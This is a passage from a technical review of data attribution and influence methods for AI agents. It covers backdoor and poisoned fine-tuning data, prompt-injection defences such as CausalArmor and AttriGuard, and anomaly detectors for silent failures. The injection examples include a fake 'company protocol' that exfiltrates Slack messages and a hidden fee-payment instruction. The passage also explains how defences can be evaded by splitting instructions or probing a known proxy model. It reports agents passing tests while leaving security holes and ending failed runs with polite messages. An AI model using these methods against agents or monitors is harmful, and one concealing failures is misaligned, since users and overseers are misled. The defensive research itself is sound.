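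EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates it one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The basic version, K-FAC, replaces those entries with two tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, that hold two million numbers in total. Building the tables takes one pass over the training data, and the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC takes another. A rank-8 adapter for the same layer has only 16,000 weights.

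Many methods also compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and store it, so each later query needs only one new gradient and quick comparisons with the stored ones. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the Hessian, computes gradients for only the last four blocks of the network and stores 64 numbers per layer. This method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that scale, computing the ranking is less of an obstacle than knowing whether it is right.

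### A test with known training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained models of the GPT-2 type on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, using this procedure:

1. They chose a fact or a grammatical construction and separated out all the training sentences that contained it.
2. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
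3. They scored about five million training sentences and checked how many of the top ten for each question contained the fact or construction.

Each question compares a correct sentence with a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score is its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the wrong one. The baseline was BM25, a standard text search that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. These are the results for the largest models:

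| What the model learned | Relevant sentences in the top ten, best influence method | Text search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers, as in "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order, as in "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative contexts, as in "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives, as in "hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% | Lower |
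| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Influence functions found relevant data, but for facts they often gave high rankings to sentences that were about the right subject but didn't state the fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23" made up 22%, a category that overlaps with the other two. The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a name in a very short text extra weight. In the invoice example, a similar mistake would put every log that mentions the supplier near the top, ahead of the few that taught the orchestrator to skip the check.

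Some of the apparent misses may be real influences, because a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself" even though it contains no reflexive pronoun. The models also learned many facts indirectly, so removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. This left 52 usable facts from the general collection and 261 from Wikipedia.

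K-FAC was the most consistent method, and comparing gradients without any Hessian was the weakest. Each model had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rankings would change with another random seed. For reflexives and negative contexts, the ranking also depended on having a wrong sentence for comparison. A developer investigating a failure can often make a similar comparison between the action the agent took and the one it should have taken.

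### Why text search is hard to beat

Comparing correct and wrong sentences put text search at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search favoured any sentence about France. It did much better when it used only the correct statement.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Text search worked well throughout because the invented names were distinctive. Gradient methods did worse as the data became more realistic. When the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered fell from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC and from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK, another approximation. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the questions reduced TRAK's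 share to almost zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the rest dilute their effect. The usual training loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact. For a simple gradient method on documents with distractors, the share recovered was 1% at first. It rose to 30% when the researchers counted only each document's top ten tokens, to 35% when they changed only the loss, and to 100% when they made both changes.

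These facts are unusually clear and each has a one-token answer, so real fine-tuning data would be harder. When the behaviour involves a distinctive name or phrase, a developer should try text search first, since it needs no gradients. Influence functions are more likely to be worth the extra computation when the harmful examples don't resemble the harm they cause.

### Tracing skills and harmful behaviour

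Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used EK-FAC to find which of about 17,000 worked solutions helped a 7-billion-parameter model reason. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. Text search would probably miss a link like this between subjects.

They then retrained the model with harder mathematics and easier programming tasks. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so doubling the score means solving about three more, but the retraining is still better evidence than the influence scores.

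Li and colleagues looked for harmful examples that they had mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data. Some taught models to answer dangerous requests, and others planted a backdoor, a trigger that causes bad behaviour. Fine-tuning with the harmful examples produced the unwanted answers in at least 99% of tests, compared with 0% to 11% without them. For Llama-2-7B, these are the shares of the top 100 examples that were among those planted:

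| Method | Dangerous requests | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| LoGra | 14.5% | 4.3% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% |

RepT describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the first token of the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely these match those of the bad output. Part of the match therefore measures how similar the prompts are, which may be enough to find planted examples that resemble each other. The comparison included six gradient methods but no text search, so it doesn't show how much of RepT's success a simple search for shared words would have achieved.

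### Harmful training data that looks normal

Reddy and colleagues provide evidence on whether influence ranking catches harms that other checks miss. They cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on 100 examples with no harmful content, selected by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were often lists or mathematics questions, which a text filter would be unlikely to remove.

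Their first test used models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

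They then removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to a standard automated attack, a larger improvement than when a language model chose what to remove. Performance on other tasks mostly stayed the same or improved. The removed data included records of failed tool calls, which are common in agents' logs. These records were only part of what the researchers removed, so the result doesn't show whether they make agents unsafe. A company that fine-tunes agents on its own logs could test this by training one model with those records and one without them.

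Reddy and colleagues compared their method with content filters, not with an anomaly detector. Their results suggest that harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety, but an anomaly detector might have flagged some of that data as unusual.

### Training on agents' own runs

There is much less research on tracing an agent's behaviour to the runs it learned from. One difficulty is that the standard formula treats training examples as independent, while an early mistake in a run can affect every later step. *IF-CPS*, a method for machines such as robots, adds up a demonstration's influence on each step of a new run:

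*IF-CPS* (2026): total influence = sum over steps t of γᵗ × influence on step t

The setting γ is slightly below 1, so early steps count more. At γ = 0.99, step 100 has a weight of 0.37. *CUPID* (2025) also uses influence functions to choose robot demonstrations, and *ATHENA* (2026) extends the idea to robot models that take in images and language. *ATHENA* argues that the score should reflect whether the robot completes the task, since small errors in predicting individual movements may not matter. For driving agents, *D'BEAST* (2026) avoids the approximation by replaying the training log exactly, with one update or one penalty left out.

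*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on its own attempts, called rollouts. Nautiyal taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with a few examples and then with bonus rewards for some early rollouts. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

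The gradient methods did not reliably find those rollouts. Their precision was about 40%, against 9% for chance, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about "QZXBT", did equally well. Both rankings mainly separated steps in which the model learned something from steps in which it didn't. When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts and corrected for how fluent they were, the main method beat chance in two of three training runs. In one of those two, the result fell back to chance with a new set of rollouts from the same model.

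There seems to be no published test that traces a decision in a multi-agent pipeline to the training data of one of its agents. IF-MAP is the closest in name. Mao and colleagues describe it as inspired by influence functions, but it changes agents' prompts and uses neither training data nor gradients.

For now, a developer who suspects a problem with a fine-tuned agent can use influence scores to choose which logs to test. In the invoice example, the developer could retrain the orchestrator with all the logs, without the 100 highest-ranked logs, and without 100 random logs, then run the whole pipeline with each version. Training each version five times would take 15 runs, compared with 10,000 to remove every log separately. If the orchestrator starts checking account numbers only when the top 100 logs are missing, the developer has found logs that affect this behavior, even if their order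 within the 100 is unreliable.

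## Prompt injection and tool results that override the user

Influence measures can help stop a harmful action, such as a fraudulent payment, if they are fast enough to check it before the agent carries it out. CausalArmor and AttriGuard, two systems from early 2026, use influence this way to defend agents against prompt injection.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a product description. The agent then follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its system prompt. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) cites a report that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive information without the user clicking on anything.

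These attacks are a good test of influence ranking because the injected text can look like routine business content but must change the agent's action to succeed. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the text describes a company protocol for new employees. It tells the agent to collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside website for an audit. This text got past PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove injected instructions.

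Content classifiers trained to recognise injected text can also miss such attacks or remove too much. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks posing as user messages succeeded 33% of the time. A classifier called PromptGuard lowered this to 20%. PIGuard, a stricter one, lowered it to 1.4%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 58% to 35%.

### How CausalArmor chooses what to clean

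CausalArmor, which Kim and colleagues developed at Google and Seoul National University, checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a program. For each one, it measures how much the action's log-probability drops without the user's request, and how much it drops without each tool result. It divides each drop by the number of tokens in the action, so that longer actions don't get higher scores. It then flags a tool result if

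influence of the result > influence of the user's request − τ

The developer sets the margin τ. At zero, CausalArmor flags only results that outweigh the request, and a larger τ makes it flag more.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of two emails, and the first contains a routine-sounding instruction to pay a fee. The agent proposes a payment call that is 20 tokens long. With invented numbers, the measurements might be:

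| Removed from the context | Log-probability of the payment call | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | – | – |
| User's request | −6 | 4 | 0.20 |
| First email | −42 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Second email | −3 | 1 | 0.05 |

At τ = 0, CausalArmor flags only the first email, because 2.00 is above the threshold of 0.20. At τ = 0.2, the threshold falls to zero, so it flags both.

Another language model then rewrites the flagged email, removing instructions and keeping the facts needed for the user's request. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning from after it read the email, and the agent chooses its action again. Across Kim and colleagues' experiments, 0.3% of attacks succeeded with the blanking and 1.75% without it. The agent takes the new action without a second check, so the defence depends heavily on how well the model rewrites the email.

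### Measuring influence with a smaller model

CausalArmor gets its probabilities from a proxy, a smaller model that reads the same context as the agent. Kim and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The proxy scores the full context, a copy without the user's request, and, for each tool result, a copy without that result. The email example therefore has four contexts.

Batching these contexts keeps the delay short, but the computation still grows with the number of results. After 50 tool results, each privileged action would require processing 52 copies of nearly the whole history.

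A proxy is useful only if it responds to the same passages as the agent. Kim and colleagues cite Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's finding that leave-one-out scores correlated at 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. Kim and colleagues tested proxies of several sizes with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion gave a near-perfect defence. The Gemma models, which Kim and colleagues note are similar to Gemini, gave the best balance of speed and protection.

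Kim and colleagues judged the proxies by how many attacks still succeeded, because they couldn't obtain Gemini's own scores at scale. A proxy that can pick out a hidden instruction may still rank the other tool results in the wrong order. An attacker who knows which proxy a company uses could test attacks on a copy of it, so Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the proxy secret or changing it regularly.

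### What selective cleaning achieves

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on 115 customer-service tasks from DoomArena, a collection of simulated attacks. The attacker could read the conversation and change the shop's product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro, the results over five repetitions were:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
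| None | 88.9% | 73.6% | 1.00 |
| Repeating the user's request | 72.7% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| PIGuard | 5.6% | 55.1% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 3.7% | 71.0% | 1.38 |

CausalArmor stopped only slightly more attacks than PIGuard, but the agent completed 16 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks with CausalArmor. The delay was measured in runs without attacks, when there should be little to clean.

DoomArena's results don't show whether the influence scores catch attacks that cleaning every tool result would miss. A second benchmark, AgentDojo, allows this comparison because Kim and colleagues also ran PromptArmor on it. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with a range for three differently worded attacks:

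| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1–8.9% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| PIGuard | 0.6–0.8% | 65.0% | 1.06 |
| PromptArmor, cleaning everything | 0.1–0.3% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| CausalArmor | 0.0–0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

Cleaning every result was almost as safe, so the influence scores are mainly useful for deciding which results to leave alone. Leaving them alone saves time and preserves information the agent needs. CausalArmor still reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 90 to 84 out of 97.

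Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

chance of a harmful action ≤ decisions × harmful options × e^−(β + γ)

Here β is the smallest gap in log-probability between the right action and any harmful one when the flagged text is absent. The cleaned text adds at least γ to that gap. Each harmful action is at most e^−(β + γ) times as likely as the right action, and summing this bound over all harmful actions and decisions gives the limit.

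With ten decisions, five harmful options and a combined gap of 8, the limit is 50 × 0.00034, or 1.7%. With a combined gap of 3, it is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is too high to be useful because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula also assumes that cleaning leaves a positive γ. Kim and colleagues show that cleaning sharply reduced the influence of injected text in their tests, but they didn't measure γ for every harmful action.

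CausalArmor also handles duplicates poorly, as leave-one-out methods usually do, so an attacker could evade it by repeating an instruction in two emails or splitting its influence among several tool results. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks in ordinary language usually depend on one decisive passage, and give examples from AgentDojo. For exceptions, they suggest measuring groups of results together, as Shapley methods do.

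### AttriGuard reruns the step

AttriGuard doesn't need probabilities. It asks whether the agent would make the same tool call if the tool results kept their facts but sounded less like commands:

1. The agent proposes one or more tool calls.
2. Another language model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data, such as a ready-made function call, into ordinary sentences and changes "you should send the report" to a statement that the text says somebody should send it.
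3. The same agent repeats the step with its real earlier actions and the rewritten results.
4. A proposed call passes if the rerun contains an identical one. If the rerun uses the same tool with different details, a model acting as judge decides whether the original call still serves the user's task.
5. If the call fails the test, AttriGuard blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning. The agent then continues.

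In the email example, if the agent instead read "the text states that the reader should pay a fee", it would probably still write the summary but no longer propose the payment. AttriGuard would therefore block the payment.

AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together, so an attacker gains less by repeating an instruction or splitting it across several results. It also needs only one rerun per step, however many results there are. But it can't rank the results, because it shows only that they drove a call, not which one was responsible.

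He and colleagues keep the real tool results for the main run because rewriting them can lose useful details. In one test, running the agent only on rewritten results stopped every attack but lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 70.6% to 61.8%. Those percentages match 24 and 21 tasks out of 34, a difference of only three tasks. The strength of the rewriting had a clearer effect on security. When the rewriting only converted structured data to sentences, 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

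On AgentDojo, He and colleagues compared AttriGuard with ten defences that require no extra training of the agent. CaMeL, the strictest, plans the agent's work without looking at outside content. This table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Llama 3.3 70B, with the attack figures averaged over four fixed kinds of attack:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task, one kind of attack |
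|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% / 15.5% | 57.6% / 59.8% | 11 / 14 |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% / 1.1% | 54.4% / 56.5% | 21 / 18 |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 38.0% / 37.0% | 165 / 105 |
| AttriGuard | 0% / 0% | 67.4% / 54.4% | 32 / 41 |

AttriGuard matched CaMeL's protection while completing far more tasks in much less time. He et al. report an average loss of about 3% on ordinary tasks, though Llama lost about 20% on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. With each extra call, the rerun is more likely to differ for harmless reasons. When attackers adapted to the defence, attacks succeeded in 7% to 10% of tests against AttriGuard and 25% to 82% against the other defences tested.

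AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with about five times for CaMeL. With Llama, the input rose from about 23,000 to 45,000 tokens per task. These figures understate total token use because they leave out the models that rewrite results and judge calls. The threefold delay includes the time those models take.

### Legitimate tool results can look like attacks

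CausalArmor relies on the user's request having the most influence over legitimate actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) shows that this often fails when the user leaves details for the agent to find. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up. The tool result then has a large influence on the payment, although the user chose the recipient.

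The first analysis covered 29 privileged actions from ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The user's request outweighed the tool results 75% of the time when the user had supplied the necessary value, but only 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up.

The researchers then built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed exactly the same, but a necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. For comparison, they also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a payment to somebody else. Their score is the influence of the user's request minus that of the tool results, so a lower score looks more like an attack. These are the average changes for two scoring models:

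| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

Moving the value to a tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. On average, it lowered the score about twice as much as making the action unauthorised did. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because thresholds that flagged no authorised actions caught 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

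Ahad and colleagues also rebuilt CausalArmor from its description, because they couldn't find released code for the part they wanted to test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, their version let 3.4% of attacks succeed, compared with at most 0.6% in Kim and colleagues' tests. In a separate check, the rebuilt version intervened in 18 of 26 legitimate actions, and each intervention added about 2.4 seconds of cleaning.

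CausalArmor can have both a low attack rate and frequent false alarms because it cleans a flagged result instead of blocking the action. Cleaning should leave a legitimate account number in place, so a false alarm mainly adds time and computation.

AttriGuard blocks calls, so its mistakes can have larger consequences. In a test of its decisions alone, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge was stricter with unauthorised actions, but many of them never reached it because the rerun had produced an identical call.

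The results were better when Ahad and colleagues let agents finish 14 tasks, with five runs in each condition. When a tool result conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard lowered the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. It blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and the agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of them. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the agent failed to do what the user wanted after all nine. Without any attack, AttriGuard lowered the share of tasks completed from 66% to 56%. This is a larger loss than He and colleagues reported, though 14 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

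The test also revealed a fault in the version of AttriGuard used. After some blocks, the next group of tool calls ran without the usual check. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which caused the unauthorised outcome. A small code change restored the check.

### Adding a test of what the user authorised

Later systems combine influence with other evidence. In Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, the agent predicts at each step which tools it is likely to use next. If it then proposes a different tool, a small Llama model scores each relevant passage from the earlier tool results:

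score = log-probability drop for the proposed tool − log-probability drop for the expected tool

Both drops are per token of the tool's name. Suppose the agent expected to read a file but proposes a payment. Removing a hidden instruction lowers the payment's log-probability by 3 and raises the file read's by 1, so the instruction scores 3 − (−1) = 4. Removing general background lowers both by 1, so the background scores 1 − 1 = 0. In CausalArmor, both passages would appear to influence the payment.

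ActGuard also merges passages with nearly the same meaning, which reduces the problem of repeated instructions. If the agent uses an expected tool, ActGuard instead searches for passages that match details such as the address or account number. A language model then checks the selected passages for injected instructions. If it finds any, ActGuard hides them and checks the agent's new action. Wang and colleagues found that ActGuard stopped about as many attacks as leading defences, and that the agent it protected completed nearly as many tasks as one that wasn't under attack. They didn't compare it with CausalArmor or AttriGuard.

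*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates influence from permission more fully. In its example, a user asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result supplies the file identifier the agent needs, but might also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outsider. The paper's system, SARA, records any actions proposed in a tool result, then checks later calls against the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls. This check lets the agent use the file identifier but not the outsider's address.

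With GPT-4o mini, SARA lowered the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 15.8% to 0.06%. SARA treats influence as a reason to examine an action more closely, so an agent can still use information it finds during the task.

### False facts in the user's own task

He et al. exclude cases where the user lets outside content fully determine the action an attacker wants. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can add a harmful job without disguising it. The researchers removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for this reason or because the attack changed only the agent's text. AttriGuard's 0% result doesn't apply to those 62 cases.

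The wrong vendor record in the invoice example would probably get past both defences. The record contains a false account number but no instruction. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the rerun would probably propose the same payment. CausalArmor might flag the record because of its influence, but the cleaning would leave the account number in place.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests a related kind of attack. In one of its 90 cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. Under that record, the refund is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so it uses the expected tool and only the amount is wrong.

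The researchers wrote the false claims in six ways and tested five models. One defence used a language model to remove injected content before the agent read it. This table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| What the claim targets | Example | No defence | Content removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rules | Policy requires adding repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
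| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | The system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | The listed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised total is the larger amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Removing content was much less effective against false facts and false readings of a record than against direct instructions. CaMeL lowered the overall attack success rate to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test CausalArmor or AttriGuard.

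An influence test could still help here, because the user has specified which record determines the refund amount. The buyer's account of the damage may affect whether the agent issues a refund, but it shouldn't change the amount. A developer could replace the buyer's figure, rerun the decision and check whether the amount changes. If it does, the agent has relied on the wrong source, even if nothing in the text resembles an instruction.

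This test wouldn't identify the false vendor record, because the database is the right source for the account number. Zhang and colleagues classify a false statement from an authorised source as misinformation instead of prompt injection, and note that detecting it usually requires independent evidence.

### Tests with several agents and anomaly detectors

Kim et al. and He et al. tested single agents, but attacks can also spread through messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 31% of the time, and that filters on incoming content never inspect the messages.

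Multi-agent systems would cause a problem for CausalArmor, which compares the influence of each tool result with that of a request it assumes is trustworthy. Suppose one agent reads a malicious email and then asks a payment agent to transfer money. If the software treats that message as the payment agent's user request, the message will have the most influence and CausalArmor will allow the transfer. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep the original user's request separate and treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Tracing the transfer back to the email would still require provenance records or a replay. There seems to be no published test of either defence in a multi-agent system.

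The comparisons also don't show whether measuring influence catches attacks that anomaly detection misses, because none of the other defences learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them. They mostly inspect content or restrict what the agent can do.

He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from those that change a detail in a call the task already requires. An anomaly detector might notice an agent that starts a bank transfer while summarising emails. It would be less likely to notice a changed account number in an expected payment, or an injected refund that follows the same steps as a legitimate one. Researchers could measure the difference by running an anomaly detector and CausalArmor on the same attacks and counting how many each catches alone. They would also need to include ordinary runs in which the agent looks up necessary details, since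 those caused many of CausalArmor's false alarms.

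## Silent failures and what anomaly detectors catch

When a hijacked agent pays the wrong account, the payment appears in its trace. Other agents stop before finishing the task, write a polite closing message and trigger no alarm. Researchers call this a silent failure, and several groups have tried to catch it with anomaly detectors.

A detector estimates whether a run went wrong, whereas an influence ranking starts from an outcome that somebody has already chosen to measure.

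### How a detector learns what is normal

A detector first turns each run into numbers. Pathak and colleagues at IBM used 16 measures, including the number of tool calls, the tokens used and the total time. Some detectors train on runs that people have labelled normal or anomalous. Others train only on normal runs, fit the tightest boundary they can around them and flag anything outside it. A third kind uses no labels and flags runs that fall into small or sparse clusters.

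Detectors can also learn the order of the steps. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a neural network to compress a sequence of steps and rebuild it. The network rebuilds strange sequences much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly. One check takes 32 milliseconds, 17 to 27 times faster than asking a language model to judge the run.

*LumiMAS* (2025) describes a detector that monitors multi-agent systems without using tokens. A second stage classifies the alerts and cuts the false-positive rate (the share of good runs that the detector flags) by about 60%, but it can mistake deliberate manipulation for an ordinary hallucination.

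### What the 98% accuracy measured

Pathak and colleagues tested their detectors on runs of the stock market assistant and the research and writing assistant. They give the totals as 4,275 and 894 runs, although their counts for the stock market assistant add up to 4,725, so two digits were probably swapped. These are the accuracies of the best detector of each kind:

| Detector | Learns from | Stock market | Research and writing |
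|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled runs of both kinds | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means | Unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

Calling every run anomalous would have been right 62% and 64% of the time, because most runs were anomalous. SVDD's results are the most useful for a developer because it trains only on successful runs, which are easier to collect than labelled failures.

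The labels make the task easier than it sounds. A run counted as anomalous if it left the path that an expert expected, recorded an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. The last rule counts even a sensible second search as a failure. The numbers of tool calls, steps and distinct steps were among the most important features, and these counts largely show whether anything was repeated. The recorded errors also weren't silent. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among the silent failures, but they didn't label any.

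XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous stock market runs in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs tended to follow short, wrong paths without loops or errors. An influence ranking might have helped with those, but nobody tried one.

### A customer-service agent that gives up

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, introduces a harder test called SILENT-Bench. An agent running on the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Software compares the final database with the correct one, so a polite reply doesn't count toward success. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded.

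The main detector uses the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. It reads them just before each action and compares them with the activations from successful runs:

score of a step = √(average of ((activation − normal mean) / normal standard deviation)²)

If a model had only two activations, and they were 3 and 1 standard deviations from normal at some step, that step's score would be √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.2. The detector gives each run the score of its most unusual step, and it uses no labelled failures.

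Naagarajan and Streif report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Signal | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Distance from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Step count | Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Cycle detection | Repeated tool calls and similar messages | 0.670 |
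| Transcript length | Amount of text | 0.640 |
| Text similarity | Difference in meaning from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Model judge | Mistral Small's estimate that the run failed | 0.433 |

On airline tasks, counting steps worked almost as well as using the activations (0.769 against 0.783), because failing agents worked longer before giving up. On retail tasks, the activations did much better (0.794 against 0.585). Correcting for run length lowered the activations' overall score to 0.679, so part of their signal also comes from length.

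Cycle detection had few loops to find because an agent can fail by stopping early, without looping. A simple check found repeated tool calls or transitions in only 27% of failed runs. The model judge labeled 99% of all runs as failures. It couldn't see the database, and some tasks required no change to it, so a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

The text detector's result depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs, it scored 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with a local model, while the activation-based detector scored 0.781 and 0.810. A text detector that works in one test environment may therefore fail in another.

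Many of the failed runs still contained a tool error. The researchers removed those runs, which left 73 truly silent failures and 62 successes. On this subset, the activations were the best signal but only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.624 with a 95% interval of 0.523 to 0.720. The text detector was no longer distinguishable from guessing.

When failures are rare, most alerts are also false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail. A version that combines activations, text and tool errors catches about 32 of them if the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of successful runs. It also flags 95 successful runs, so only a quarter of its alerts are real. If 1% of runs fail, 6% of its alerts are real. A developer who replayed every flagged run to find the cause of failure would use most of the computation on runs that had succeeded.

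The detector itself takes about a third of a millisecond per run and can work from as few as five successful runs. But it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API usually don't provide, and a separate set of successful runs for each type of task.

### Most of the failures had no harmful step

Naagarajan and Streif then looked for the step that made each failure unavoidable. They replayed the agent's recorded database changes up to a given step, applied the remaining correct actions, and checked whether the database could still reach the right state. A step was decisive if the right state was reachable before it but not after. An example would be cancelling a booking that no later action can restore.

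The agent took an irreversible action in only 66 of the 596 failures (11%). In the others, it just didn't do what the customer needed, so an analyst looking for a harmful action would find none to rank first.

Influence ranking could still help explain why the agent gave up. An analyst could remove a confusing tool result or let the agent reconsider the hand-off. But this agent completed only about one run in ten, so a second attempt would usually fail too, and most effects would be small. Forcing the agent to take the missing action would be more informative, but the analyst would need to know which action was missing, and influence ranking can't identify it because it ranks only what the trace contains.

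The share of failures with a verified step varies widely:

| Tasks | Agent's model | Failures checked | With a verified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Mistral Small 24B | 30 | 0% |
| Retail | Llama 3.1 8B | 442 | 2% |
| Programming | CoderForge 32B | 198 | 8% |
| Airline | Llama 3.1 8B | 154 | 36% |
| Retail, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63% |
| Telecoms, newer benchmark | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87% |

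The 11% figure describes a weak agent on two kinds of task. GPT-4.1's failures contained many more irreversible steps, but the benchmark changed along with the model, so the table can't show whether the model or the benchmark caused the difference. The share also depends on how a decisive step is defined. In the programming runs, it rises from 8% to 52% if a step counts as decisive once the standard fix no longer applies cleanly to the code.

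Omissions are also common in security work. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair code that had to be secure. Of 1,030 runs, 170 passed the available functional checks but left or created a security hole. In 48% of those 170 runs, the agent had omitted a necessary protection. In one task, an agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the command that let an attacker run code. Agents assigned to review the work didn't stop the confirmed failures. The researchers used automatic scanners to select cases for manual review, so the count excludes holes that scanners can't recognise.

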